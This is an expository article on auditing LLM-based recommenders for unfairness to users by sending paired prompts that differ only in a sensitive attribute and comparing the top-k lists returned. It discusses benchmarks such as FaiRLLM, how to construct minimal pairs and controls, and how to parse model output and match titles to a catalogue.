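# Testing language-model recommenders for unfairness to users with paired prompts and top-k list comparison

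## Recommendation by language model and fairness to users

A recommender system is software that picks a few items a particular person may want, such as films, songs, news stories or jobs, from a collection too large for anyone to look through. It usually presents them as a top-k list, which is the first k recommended items in order. For example, a top-10 list of films has ten films. People can now also get such a list by asking a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in ordinary words. An LLM that produces or ranks recommendations in response to a written request is an LLM recommender.

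A request for recommendations may reveal that the user is a woman, seventy or Muslim, and the language model's answer may change because of it. Gender, age and religion are sensitive attributes, meaning user characteristics that should not cause worse treatment. To find out whether they do, auditors send a model two requests that differ only in the attribute and compare the top-k lists it returns. The procedure is inexpensive to run and needs no access to the model's internals, which explains much of its appeal. Interpreting a difference between the lists is harder and depends on distinctions that predate language models.

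### Scored catalogues and written lists

Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, described collaborative filtering as the dominant method of recommendation. A collaborative filter uses only records of who clicked, rated or bought what, and ignores users' demographics and items' attributes. It computes a score for each pairing of a user with an item, then shows each user the k items with the highest scores. An auditor with access to the system can read the score of every item in the catalogue, including those that missed the list.

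Language models are used at several points in this process. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that extract preferences and item features for another system, models that reorder a shortlist retrieved by another system, and models that write the list themselves. Some also write the explanations. A model that writes the list needs no catalogue and computes no table of scores. It generates titles as text from associations learned in training, and it can name any film, including one that does not exist.

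One advantage of LLM recommenders is that they need only a sentence about what a newcomer likes, whereas collaborative filtering struggles with users who have no viewing history. But LLM recommenders also have more sources of bias. Ma and colleagues list the knowledge a model acquired in pretraining, the design of the prompt and the order of the candidates, in addition to the skewed interaction data that affected older systems. A collaborative filter may pick up gender only indirectly, from clicks, but an LLM can receive the word "female" itself, after training on an enormous amount of text about what women supposedly enjoy.

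Unfair recommendations matter in practice because people ask chatbots what to buy and where to work. When OpenAI announced a shopping feature in November 2025, it said that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT to find, understand and compare products. Such requests are a small share of ChatGPT conversations, as *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* (Southern, 2026) reports, but with so many users they still produce a lot of recommendations. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes product suggestions fitted to a user's budget, preferences and constraints, on both free and paid plans. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Find live jobs and format your resume in ChatGPT* (2026) announced live job listings personalised to the user's experience, at first only in the United States according to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a career platform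 with job search*. The stakes are higher for jobs than for films, because a poor list of jobs can lower someone's salary.

These products differ from a bare language model in two ways that matter for testing. First, ChatGPT's 2025 shopping feature draws on past conversations and stored memory of the user, so a sensitive attribute can reach the model without appearing in the request. Second, many deployed assistants combine a language model with other data sources or recommendation systems. Merchants' own product feeds supply the catalogue for ChatGPT's shopping results. PPC Land's *Spotify is now inside Claude and it knows what you like* (2026) reports that Spotify announced music and podcast recommendations in Anthropic's assistant Claude on April 23, 2026. Those recommendations came from Spotify's own personalisation technology. Paired prompts can still reveal a gap in what users of such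 a product receive, but the gap might come from either the language model or the engine behind it.

### Fair to whom, and in what sense

Burke sorted fairness problems in recommendation by whose interests are at stake. Consumer-side fairness is fairness to the people who receive recommendations. Burke's example is a bank that recommends its own credit cards. There are no outside suppliers to treat unfairly, so the only question is whether customers from a protected group get worse offers. Provider-side fairness is fairness to those whose items the system recommends, such as small craft sellers on the marketplace Etsy, who need a reasonable share of attention to survive. Some systems need both kinds of fairness. A rental site should show minority applicants properties similar to those it shows white applicants, and should send well-qualified tenants to minority landlords as often as to white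 ones. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) makes the same distinction, using the terms "user-side" and "item-side".

Changing a user's attribute in a prompt tests only fairness to users. A model that recommended the same twenty Hollywood films to every user would pass the test perfectly, even though it would give independent film-makers no exposure.

Even on the consumer side, unequal treatment is hard to define, because a recommender exists to treat people differently. Burke considered a site that wants men and women with similar qualifications to see jobs of similar rank and salary. The site could fail without using gender, for instance if men click more optimistically on high-paying jobs and the system learns from the clicks. The operator can at least compare the salaries of recommended jobs across groups, although some people would trade pay for flexible hours or a shorter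 commute. Films, books and music have no shared ranking from better to worse that an auditor could use to show that women got the worse ones. This may be partly why *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey of the field before LLM recommenders, found so much variation in how researchers approached the problem.

Definitions of fairness also divide into group and individual ones. Group fairness compares statistics across groups. Under demographic parity, for example, a lender approves the same proportion of men and women; under equality of opportunity, it approves the same proportion of the men and women who would repay. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar results, so someone must decide who counts as similar. A system that satisfies one definition may not satisfy the others, since it can treat two groups identically on average while favouring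 half the members of each and wronging the other half.

### Counterfactual fairness and the swapped word

The individual definition closest in spirit to paired prompts comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

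$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a]$$

for every outcome y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Here a is the person's actual value of the sensitive attribute, and x is everything else observed about the person. U stands for background factors that nobody observes and that the attribute does not cause. The subscript on Ŷ gives the value of the attribute under which the person receives the prediction: the actual one on the left, the imagined one on the right.

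The definition requires a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about which traits influence which. The calculation infers the background factors U from the known facts about a person, then sets the attribute to its other value and recomputes everything the attribute influences. This last step makes the definition demanding. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) explains that "other things being equal" applies here only to traits that are not downstream of the attribute, and that the rest must change with it.

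Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges that race, even though it never uses race. In the causal model, changing a driver's race also changes the car's colour and therefore the price. In a linear model, an insurer that uses both colour and race can set counterfactually fair prices by subtracting the part of the colour preference that comes from race and pricing only the aggressiveness that remains.

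For these insurers, the equivalent of a prompt pair is two applications that list different races but the same red car. Only the second insurer's price differs between the two, so the test flags the fair insurer and clears the unfair one.

When an auditor inserts "female" into a request from a fan of some director, the favourite director stays the same, though in real life gender may have had some influence on who that favourite is. Because the edit changes a label and none of the things that normally come with it, it is a much weaker intervention than changing the attribute in a causal model. Kusner and colleagues similarly observe that experiments that randomise the names on job applications intervene on one aspect of race, which they call "race perception". This is narrower than race but still important, since an employer who rejects applications because of the applicant's name is discriminating.

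Swapping a word in the prompt is a weaker intervention than changing gender in a causal model, but it avoids two problems. A causal model of how gender shapes taste in films would rest on assumptions that no data can fully test, as Kusner and colleagues concede about such models in general. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that somebody must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. The word swap shows how a language model responds to a stated attribute, which is worth knowing as long as nobody reports the result as counterfactual fairness.

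### The FaiRLLM test

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, turned the word swap into FaiRLLM, which they believed was the first fairness benchmark for LLM recommenders. They did not use the existing measures for conventional recommenders, for two reasons. Those measures often require the score that a system gives each item, which a model that writes out titles does not readily supply. They also require a fixed set of candidate items from a particular dataset. An LLM can recommend anything it has learned about, so confining it to a few thousand listed films would limit what it could recommend and test its fairness under conditions that ordinary users don't meet.

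The first reason seems solid for an auditor who sees only the text of the answer. The second holds for someone who types an open question into a chatbot, but much less for an assistant that chooses from merchants' feeds. Some later researchers have gone back to fixed pools. Ma and colleagues describe datasets that hold the candidates constant and vary the user's profile, which gives the auditor more control.

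Zhang and colleagues define fairness as the absence of prejudice or favouritism toward users with particular values of a sensitive attribute "when generating recommendations without using such sensitive information". The quoted condition determines the design of the whole test. Users may not disclose a sensitive attribute such as race or religion, perhaps for privacy, but the model must still produce a list for them. If that default list is close to the one it would give a user identified as a man and far from the one it would give a user identified as a woman, then women who don't state their gender get a list less like the one meant for them than men do.

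The test therefore takes the default as its reference point. It has three steps:

1. Send a neutral prompt, a request that states no sensitive attribute, and keep the resulting neutral list.
2. Add one value of the attribute to the same request, which makes it a sensitive prompt, and keep the resulting sensitive list. Do this for every value of the attribute.
3. Compute how similar each sensitive list is to the neutral list, and compare the similarities.

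In an invented example, a user says they are a fan of Steven Spielberg and asks a model for five films. The model returns *Jaws*, *E.T.*, *Jurassic Park*, *Schindler's List* and *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. When the auditor sends the same request from "a male fan" of Spielberg, the model replaces only *E.T.*, with *Saving Private Ryan*. For "a female fan", it keeps only *E.T.* and *Schindler's List* and adds *The Color Purple*, *The Terminal* and *Little Women*. The neutral list shares four films with the male list and two with the female list, so on this one request, the model's recommendations for a fan of unstated gender are closer to those for a man.

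Because a result for one director proves little, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison across 500 directors, asking for 20 titles each time, and averaged the similarities for each value of the attribute. Two metrics, SNSR and SNSV, measure how far apart these averages are. A larger spread counts as greater unfairness on the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues class this as consumer-side group fairness, but they note that conventional group measures compare the recommendations, or their quality, directly between groups, whereas FaiRLLM compares each group's distance from the neutral list. If the model had replaced three of the five films for men as well as for women, the two groups would have scored equally and the benchmark would have shown no unfairness, however crude the replacements. The benchmark also contains no information about whether the woman in the example would rather watch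 *Little Women* or *Jaws*. Ma and colleagues raise the same problem for all tests of this kind, since a difference between lists may reflect a legitimate difference in preferences.

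## Writing the pair of prompts

A recommendation request in an audit has four parts: a sentence that sets the task, evidence of the user's taste, a slot for the sensitive attribute, and the number of items wanted. The two prompts in a pair should differ only in that slot, because otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the attribute caused the difference between the lists.

### The FaiRLLM template

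Zhang and colleagues fit all four parts into two sentences. Their neutral prompt for FaiRLLM opens with "I am a fan of [name]" and then asks for a list of song or film titles. The name, a famous singer or director, is the only evidence of the user's taste. The sensitive prompt is the same except that it opens with "I am a [attribute] fan of [name]".

The names were those of the 500 most popular singers from a list of MTV's top 10,000 artists, and the 500 directors with the most popular films and television shows on IMDB. A title counted as popular if it had more than 2,000 reviews and a rating above 7. Famous people were chosen so that the model would probably have come across them in training. This is sensible for a first test, but it doesn't show how the model treats fans of obscure directors. A model that has little training data on a director may depend more on the attribute.

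The attribute slot holds a value for one of eight attributes: age, gender, race, religion, occupation, country, continent or body type (which the benchmark calls "physics"). Zhang and colleagues combined every name with every value. The values "male" and "female" alone give 1,000 sensitive film prompts to compare with 500 neutral ones. Both words appear with the same 500 directors, so the imaginary men and women have identical tastes.

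The values for race are "African American", "black", "white" and "yellow". The first two overlap, and hardly anyone would introduce themselves as "a yellow fan" of a singer. If that prompt produces an unusual list, the cause may be the strange and offensive wording rather than the race it is meant to convey.

The number of titles the prompt asks for also matters. A popular singer usually has 20 well-known songs to fill the list, but many directors haven't made 20 films, so the model has to add other directors' films or invent titles. The attribute can then influence the answer more, which may partly explain why the film lists changed more than the music lists in their results.

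### Real histories as evidence of taste

*CFaiRLLM* (Deldjoo and Di Noia, 2024) builds its prompts from the records of real people, which give a fuller picture of a user's taste than one director's name. It uses about 150 users from each of two public datasets, MovieLens (film ratings) and LastFM (music listening). The detailed film prompt summarises the genres and years a user prefers, such as dramas and romantic comedies from 1951 to 1997, names ten films the user has seen, and asks for ten recommendations. The dataset also contains films the user rated later, so an auditor can check the recommendations against them, which is impossible for an imaginary fan of Spielberg.

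The average MovieLens user in the sample had about 123 ratings available for building a profile, and the full list would often have exceeded the models' length limits. Deldjoo and Di Noia therefore tried three rules for choosing ten films: ten at random, the ten the user rated highest, or the ten most recent. The rules produce different profiles of the same user. A random selection can include films the user disliked. The highest-rated films may be ones that almost everybody likes, and they acknowledge that liking *Star Wars* or *Titanic* may not capture what is particular to a user.

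Recommendation quality is another reason, besides length limits, to keep a history short. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) also used ten items, because earlier work had found that language models recommend less well when given more. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 20 books, films or games. It sorted each history by rating and then by date, so that the same user always gets the same profile, and added the proportions of the user's most common genres. These choices quickly multiply the number of possible prompts. *FairEvalLLM* (Deldjoo, 2024) tested more than 50 set-ups on 80 users from each of two datasets.

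With real histories, the neutral prompt may not be neutral, because ten films can suggest a user's age or gender. If the films already lead the model to recommend what it would recommend to a woman, adding "female" will change little, and the test will show a small effect even though gender influenced both lists. Deldjoo's results are at least compatible with this, since they showed no significant unfairness in the set-ups that stated a sensitive attribute, but significant unfairness between demographic groups in those that did not.

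The prompts also differ in who is speaking. FaiRLLM writes as a person typing into a chatbot ("I am a fan"), whereas the prompts built from histories describe "the user" in the third person, as a company's software might when it passes a customer's profile to a model. An auditor should pick the form that matches the product, since a result for one may not hold for the other.

### Stated attributes and implicit cues

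FaiRLLM states the user's sensitive attribute explicitly in the prompt. Rotar and colleagues point out that people looking for work rarely state their gender, because it may be irrelevant to the request or even count against them. A model can still infer it from an implicit cue, such as a name or a pronoun.

Rotar and colleagues tested this with news and jobs. Their baseline prompt tells the model that it is a recommender system, lists ten items from the user's history, and asks for five titles that "might be suitable for this user". In the sensitive versions, they replaced "this user" to indicate gender or age. For gender they used "him", "her" or "them". For age they used six social roles: a high school student, a college student, a working professional, someone with young children, a senior citizen and a retired person.

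Pronouns work well for varying gender because "suitable for her" still refers to the person whose history came before and adds almost nothing except gender. "Them" is an exception because it might indicate a nonbinary user but is also the usual pronoun for someone whose gender is unknown. A list for "them" that matches the neutral list is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats nonbinary people.

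Earlier studies mentioned by Rotar and colleagues used names, email addresses, dialect and items associated with stereotypes. These cues are realistic, but they can change more between the two prompts than the attribute being tested. A first name can suggest a generation or social class as well as a gender. Dialect can alter most of the words in the request. An item associated with a stereotype, such as a favourite singer, is also evidence of taste, so a good recommender should respond to it.

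Implicit cues also make a null result ambiguous. If the list stays the same when "Emily" replaces "James", the model may have disregarded gender, or it may never have inferred it. Stating the gender explicitly removes that doubt. I expect a careful audit to need both kinds of cue, because explicit cues test whether the attribute can change the list, and implicit cues test whether it does so in the kind of request people actually write.

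### Combining attributes

Intersectional prompts combine attributes such as gender, age and race, because a model may associate "young adult female" with things it associates with neither "young adult" nor "female". Deldjoo and Di Noia crossed two sexes with three age bands to get six groups. In *FairEval*, Sah, Lian and colleagues (2025) extended the FaiRLLM template to "I am a [race/gender] [occupation] fan of" an artist or director, and doubled the number of names to 1,000 singers and 1,000 directors. They also wrote prompts that describe the user's personality.

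One of their examples shows why such prompts are hard to interpret. A neutral request for science fiction produced *Blade Runner 2049* and *The Matrix*. For a "Mid-Eastern female professor", the model suggested *Lawrence of Arabia* and *The King's Speech*, neither of which is science fiction. The prompt introduced a region, a gender and a profession together, so any of them could be responsible. The region seems to explain *Lawrence of Arabia*, but the reason for *The King's Speech* is unclear.

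To separate the effects in a description such as "young adult female", an auditor has to send the same request with the full description, with "young adult" alone, and with "female" alone. The combination is interesting only if it changes the list in a way that the two parts don't explain. A longer description might also move the list further from the neutral one just because it adds words to the prompt.

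### Neutral lists and direct pairs

All the designs described so far compare a sensitive prompt with a neutral one. FairGap, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues, instead compares two sensitive prompts directly. In the gender pair, one prompt contains the sentence "The user is a woman" and the other "The user is a man". The age pair contrasts a person in their 20s with a person in their 50s, and the race pair contrasts a Black individual with a white individual. Everything else in the two prompts is the same, including the user's history.

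A direct pair, with one prompt for each group, can reveal differences that comparing each group's list with the neutral list misses. Suppose the neutral list has ten films. The list for a man keeps the first five and adds five new ones, while the list for a woman keeps the last five and adds five different new ones. The two lists have no film in common, but each shares five with the neutral list, so FaiRLLM's metrics, SNSR and SNSV, would both be zero if they counted only shared titles.

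Direct pairs also have the advantage that both prompts contain an extra sentence of the same form. If adding any sentence about the user would change the list somewhat, it would do so for both prompts.

However, a direct pair provides no information about users who don't disclose their gender, which was the concern behind FaiRLLM. An attribute with many values also needs many direct pairs; four values make six. For gender, though, the obvious solution is to send all three prompts and compare each list with the other two, which takes one more request per user than a direct pair.

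| Audit | Evidence of taste | Attribute cue | Comparison | Items compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One famous singer or director | Stated, one attribute at a time | With neutral | 20 |
| Sah and colleagues | One famous singer or director | Stated, single or combined | With neutral | 25 |
| Deldjoo and Di Noia | Genre summary and 10 items | Stated sex, age or both | With neutral | 10 |
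| Rotar and colleagues | 10 news items or jobs | Pronoun or social role | With neutral | 5 |
| Lu and colleagues | Genre summary and up to 20 items | Stated gender, age or race | Direct | 10 |

### Checking that only the attribute changed

A pair is minimal if its prompts differ in the sensitive attribute and in nothing else that could affect the recommendations. A program can easily check part of this. Lu and colleagues admitted a pair to FairGap only after a program had replaced the attribute sentence in one prompt with its counterpart and confirmed that the result matched the other prompt exactly.

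The detailed prompts that Deldjoo and Di Noia print would fail this check. Their neutral example gives each film a rating, such as 5/5, and asks for films the user will enjoy. The sensitive example identifies the user as female, leaves out the ratings, and contains the phrase "Taking into account the user's sensitive attribute (Female)". The ratings may have been left out only to shorten the printed example. The added phrase is a more serious problem because it instructs the model to use gender. If the list then changes, the model may only have followed that instruction, so the change is poor evidence of what would happen if a user merely mentioned being a woman.

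A larger problem may affect their random histories. Deldjoo and Di Noia measured how far the neutral and sensitive lists agreed with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of titles on both lists divided by the number of different titles on either. When the prompts stated the user's sex, the results were:

| How the ten films were chosen | Similarity for men | Similarity for women |
|---|---|---|
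| At random | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| Highest rated | 0.676 | 0.613 |
| Most recent | 0.634 | 0.592 |

For two lists of ten films, a similarity of 0.68 means about eight shared films, and 0.17 means about three. The overlap may be smaller with random histories simply because the neutral and sensitive prompts contained different films. It is hard to see why stating a user's sex would change the recommendations so much more when the history is random. Deldjoo and Di Noia do not say whether they drew ten random films once per user and reused them, or drew again for each prompt.

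If they drew again, the two histories would have had almost nothing in common. Each film in the second draw has a 10 in 123 chance of having been in the first, so for a user with the average number of ratings the expected number of shared films is

$$10 \times \frac{10}{123} \approx 0.8.$$

The model would then have received the same genre summary but almost entirely different films, so three shared recommendations out of ten would be unsurprising.

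The missing ratings can't easily explain the gap. Omitting them should do more harm to a random history, which may include films the user hated, than to a list of favourites. But recent histories can also include disliked films, and their similarity was around 0.6. Only the random histories change when the films are selected a second time. The most likely explanation seems to be that Deldjoo and Di Noia drew the films twice, though this is unproven. Checking the code or the stored prompts could confirm it or rule it out.

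The answer affects how to read Deldjoo and Di Noia's conclusions. The gap between men and women was smallest for random histories, at 0.001, and they took such low gaps to mean that random selection did well on this measure of fairness. If every pair mixed two different histories, the gap was small only because the difference in histories changed the lists for men and women equally. They also concluded that the rule for choosing films matters more than whether the profile has 5, 10 or 15 of them, but drawing a new history for each prompt could have produced much of that effect too.

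Even if each user's two prompts match perfectly, the groups being compared may have different histories. Deldjoo and Di Noia group users by recorded sex, so the score for men comes from men's histories and the score for women from women's. A difference between the scores could reflect the films in those histories. FaiRLLM and FairGap avoid this by pairing every identity with the same evidence of taste.

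When Rotar and colleagues specify a social role by replacing "this user" with "a college student", the edit is small, but it changes the task in a way that no text comparison can detect. The prompt now asks for titles suitable for a college student, which sounds like a request on behalf of students in general rather than the person with this history. This wording may partly explain why, for news, the lists for social roles shared almost no titles with the neutral lists. Writing "this user, a college student" would have made it clear that the request was still for the same person.

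Second, being a student is a good reason to recommend different jobs, since students often want internships or part-time work. Rotar and colleagues dropped "high school student" and "retired individual" from the jobs test, partly to focus on full-time work, but they kept "college student" and "senior citizen", which raise much the same problem. Stating an age would be cleaner, though it can clash with the user's history. If the prompt describes a 22-year-old who has been applying to run hospitals, the model's answer may reflect that contradiction more than the user's age.

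The exact wording of an attribute can matter even when the pair is minimal. Lu and colleagues tried four ways of expressing age on the same model and films, and measured how much the lists differed on a scale where 0 means identical:

| Age pair | Difference between lists |
|---|---|
| In their 20s / in their 50s | 0.620 |
| In their 30s / in their 60s | 0.643 |
| A 25-year-old / a 55-year-old | 0.469 |
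| A young adult / an older adult | 0.524 |

The first three pairs all span about 30 years, yet their scores vary considerably. Age affected the lists in every version, but an auditor who had used only "a 25-year-old" would have reported a much smaller effect than one who had used "in their 20s". It's better to test several wordings and report the range.

The position of the attribute in the prompt is also worth recording. Lu and colleagues put it before the user's history in their printed template but describe it as coming after the history in their appendix on the model's internals. Either position gives a minimal pair, but the two may give different lists, so anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which to use.

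### A sound pair, a flawed pair and a control

The following prompt, written for illustration, applies these lessons:

> You recommend films. The user is a woman. She gave five stars to *Chariots of Fire*, *Sabrina* and *E.T.* Recommend ten other films for this user, best first. Write only the titles, one per line.

If a prompt describes the user with the sentence "She is a woman", the auditor has to change both "She" and "woman" to turn it into the prompt for a man. The pair is still fair because both words convey gender, but the test now measures the effect of two cues, and a neutral version would need a third pronoun. Replacing "She" with "The user" solves this. The auditor can then write "The user is a man" for the direct comparison and "The user is a person" for the neutral one, which keeps the sentence and removes only the gender. All three prompts contain the same films, ratings and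 request.

A flawed pair might start from the same neutral prompt and compare it with this one:

> You recommend films. The user is a female college student. Considering this, and her love of films like *Chariots of Fire*, suggest ten films suitable for a college student.

The second prompt adds gender, an occupation and an instruction to use both. It also drops two of the three films and all of the ratings, and it requests films that suit students instead of this user. The lists will almost certainly differ, but a tester could learn almost nothing about the effect of gender from the difference.

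According to *PerFairX* (Sah, 2025), a slightly different description of a user can lead to entirely different recommendations. Even in a sound pair of prompts, then, adding the user's gender might change the list merely because it changes the wording. A control with an irrelevant attribute helps rule this out. In the FaiRLLM template, the auditor could send "I am a left-handed fan of Steven Spielberg" alongside "I am a female fan of Steven Spielberg" and compare both lists with the one from the neutral prompt.

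Suppose the "female" list shares six of ten films with the neutral list. If the "left-handed" list also shares six, the auditor has no evidence that gender matters more than any other added word. If it shares nine, gender probably does matter more. An irrelevant word may have associations of its own, so the auditor should use several and look at the range of overlaps. For direct pairs, the auditor can use "left-handed" against "right-handed" as the control.

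The misspellings that Zhang and colleagues tested, such as "Afrian" for "African", show whether an effect survives a typing error. They can't show how much the list would change without the intended attribute, because the attribute is still recognisable.

The irrelevant-word control matters most for claims that an attribute changes recommendations at all. It matters less for a comparison between "male" and "female", because each prompt adds one ordinary word and the effect of adding a word should roughly cancel out. The effect cancels less well between "white" and "African American", which differ in length, or between "white" and "yellow", because people commonly use only the first to describe themselves. Repeating an identical prompt is a separate control for run-to-run variation, and it can't replace the irrelevant word because it doesn't change the wording.

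## Turning model output into two comparable lists

A language model answers a recommendation request with text. When asked for films, it may number them, comment on them, misspell a title or name a film that doesn't exist. An auditor has to turn each answer into a clean list before comparing anything, and how they do this can change the similarity score a great deal even when the recommendations stay the same.

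### Decoding settings

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ that could come next, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/\tau}}$$

Here τ is the temperature. Raising it increases the chance of picking unlikely tokens. At τ = 0, the program always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The top-p setting limits the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

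Zhang and colleagues set both of these and a penalty on repeated words to zero for FaiRLLM, so that others could reproduce their lists. Deldjoo and Di Noia report no temperature. *Reproducing FACTER* (Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues, 2026) re-tested a method for making LLM recommenders fairer, using a temperature of 0.7 and three random seeds.

Greedy decoding removes deliberate randomness, but it shows only the most likely output at each step. Suppose the word "female" raises the chance that a list opens with *Little Women* from 5% to 40%, while *Jaws* stays ahead at 45%. A greedy test would show *Jaws* first with or without the word, but many women using a chatbot that samples its answers would now see *Little Women* first. If the two films were almost tied, a trivial edit to the prompt could swap them, and the rest of the list might change too because each title depends on those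 before it. An audit of a real product should therefore use the product's own settings and average over several runs.

Auditors who run a model on their own hardware can use the same random draws for both prompts, which removes some of the chance variation, at least until the two outputs diverge. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (Goksu, Yilmaz and Oguducu, 2026) specifies this method for sampled output.

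### From text to titles

The easiest way to get clean titles is to ask for them in a fixed format. *Reproducing FACTER* prompts the model for ten titles as a JSON array, which programs can read directly. Deldjoo and Di Noia instead extracted titles and release years from the answers with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. The year distinguishes the 1954 *Sabrina* from the 1995 remake.

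Even recent models sometimes break the format. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) put the same 150 car requests to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 at temperature zero. Three GPT answers did not fit the required format for names. The parser failed on eight Opus answers, and Opus abstained once. Losing 2% to 6% of answers would matter little if the losses were spread evenly across groups. But if a model refuses more often when the prompt mentions race, deleting the failures removes some of the worst treatment from the data. Auditors should count failures separately for each group and apply the same retry rule to every prompt.

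The next step is to convert different spellings of the same title to one form. Deldjoo and Di Noia converted titles to lower case and stripped stray spaces. This doesn't fix titles like *The Matrix*, which MovieLens stores as "Matrix, The (1999)". Goksu and colleagues had to move the article back to the front of 714 of the 3,883 MovieLens titles. Without that step, an exact search would miss 18% of the catalogue.

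Titles in different languages cause a similar problem. When Zhang and colleagues sent their film prompts in Chinese, ChatGPT returned lists that mixed Chinese and English titles at random, and similarity fell well below the English results. They identified films by title, so one film under two names counted as two films. If two lists contain the same ten films, but three have Chinese titles in one list and English titles in the other, the lists share seven of thirteen distinct titles, and their Jaccard similarity is 0.54 instead of 1.

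This lowers similarity without changing fairness if it affects all groups equally, but it might not. A prompt from "an Asian fan" could produce more titles written in Chinese than one from "an American fan", and the benchmark would count the difference in language as a difference in treatment. Replacing each title with an identifier, such as its IMDb number, solves this if the database includes foreign titles.

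*Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, by Sah, Lian and colleagues, reports the same mixture for French film prompts sent to Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is weak corroboration, however, because on two of the paper's similarity measures, all 32 unfairness values for Gemini's film lists equal FaiRLLM's values for ChatGPT's music lists to four decimal places, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

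### Matching titles to a catalogue

Deldjoo and Di Noia found each title's identifier using difflib, a Python tool that scores how similar two strings are. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the strings. Their program took the most similar title in the database if its score passed a threshold, which they don't state.

The threshold matters because similar strings can name different films:

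| Model's title | Catalogue title | Same film? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky II | Rocky III | No | 0.94 |
| Se7en | Seven | Yes | 0.80 |
| E.T. | E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial | Yes | 0.27 |

If the catalogue lacks *Rocky II*, any similarity threshold low enough to match *Se7en* to *Seven* will also match *Rocky II* to *Rocky III*. A list of alternative titles would help more than a better threshold.

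Miró López-Feliu and colleagues matched titles by meaning instead of spelling. Their program converts every title to a vector, a long list of numbers, using a model trained to give related texts similar vectors. For each recommended title, it finds the catalogue title with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and accepts the match if the similarity is at least 0.65. They took this threshold from FACTER's published code because the FACTER paper doesn't mention it.

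Of the titles Llama 3 recommended, 72% to 75% matched an entry in MovieLens, and 88% to 90% matched one in Amazon's film and television catalogue. The MovieLens rate also depended on the model and the prompt. Mistral's rate was 59% to 61%, and adding a fairness instruction to Llama 2's prompt lowered its rate from 71% to 62%.

A real title can go unmatched because the catalogue lacks it. This version of MovieLens contains no films released after 2000, so a good recommendation of *Inception* would count as invalid. Matching can also pick the wrong item. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues found that the first season of an Amazon series could be accepted as a match for the second. Near matches are also easier to find in the Amazon catalogue, which has 60,175 items against 3,706 in MovieLens, so the higher rate for Amazon doesn't show that the model knew that catalogue better.

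Simple text searches can produce many false matches. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes an audit of company recommendations that searched for the accounting firm EY as the lower-case string "ey". The search found it in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, presumably because words like "they" and "key" contain the same letters. Stricter matching at word boundaries found it in 437. Checking a few dozen matches by hand would have exposed the error, and in a fairness audit that sample should include answers from every group.

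### Invented items, repeats and short lists

Suppose two lists of ten films have five real films in common, and the other five in each list, two real and three nonexistent, appear only in that list. If the auditor keeps the nonexistent films, the lists share five of fifteen distinct titles, and the Jaccard similarity is 0.33. Deleting them leaves seven films in each list, with five of nine distinct titles shared, and the similarity rises to 0.56.

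Both figures are defensible. The first covers everything the user received, and the second covers only the recommendations the user could follow. The auditor should report both, along with the invention rate for each group, because a list with three nonexistent films is worse for the user however much it overlaps with anyone else's.

When a list names a film more than once, the safest rule is to keep the first appearance and delete the later ones. If two identical ten-item lists each name one film twice, they share nine distinct films, and their similarity should be 1. A program that removes repeats when counting shared titles but still counts ten titles in each list gives 9/(10 + 10 − 9), or 0.82.

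Deleting invalid items leaves lists of unequal length. An auditor can request fifteen films for every user and keep the first ten valid ones, but this counts films further down the list than the user may read. Cutting both lists to the length of the shorter one avoids that but discards valid recommendations. The auditor should choose a rule before anyone looks at the results.

### Open requests and fixed candidates

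Many of these problems disappear if the prompt supplies the films and asks the model only to rank them. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues tried this with 40 candidates per user, consisting of the next ten films the user rated and 30 chosen at random. They measured the gap between groups by averaging the vectors of each group's recommendations and taking the largest cosine distance between two groups. With Llama 3 on MovieLens, and no fairness instruction, the gaps were much smaller in the ranking task:

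| Attribute | Open request | Ranking 40 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| Occupation | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Age | 0.143 | 0.046 |

Ranking a fixed set of candidates leaves less room for recommendations to differ, as Miró López-Feliu and colleagues suggest, so more similar lists don't necessarily mean the model is fairer. Two random selections of ten films from the same 40 share 2.5 films on average, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.15, while two random selections of ten from all of MovieLens share almost none. Similarity scores from ranking therefore aren't comparable with scores from open-ended recommendation.

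The ranking task also makes the model look like a better recommender. The model found 43% of the user's next ten films, up from 3%, but choosing ten of the 40 candidates at random would find 25%.

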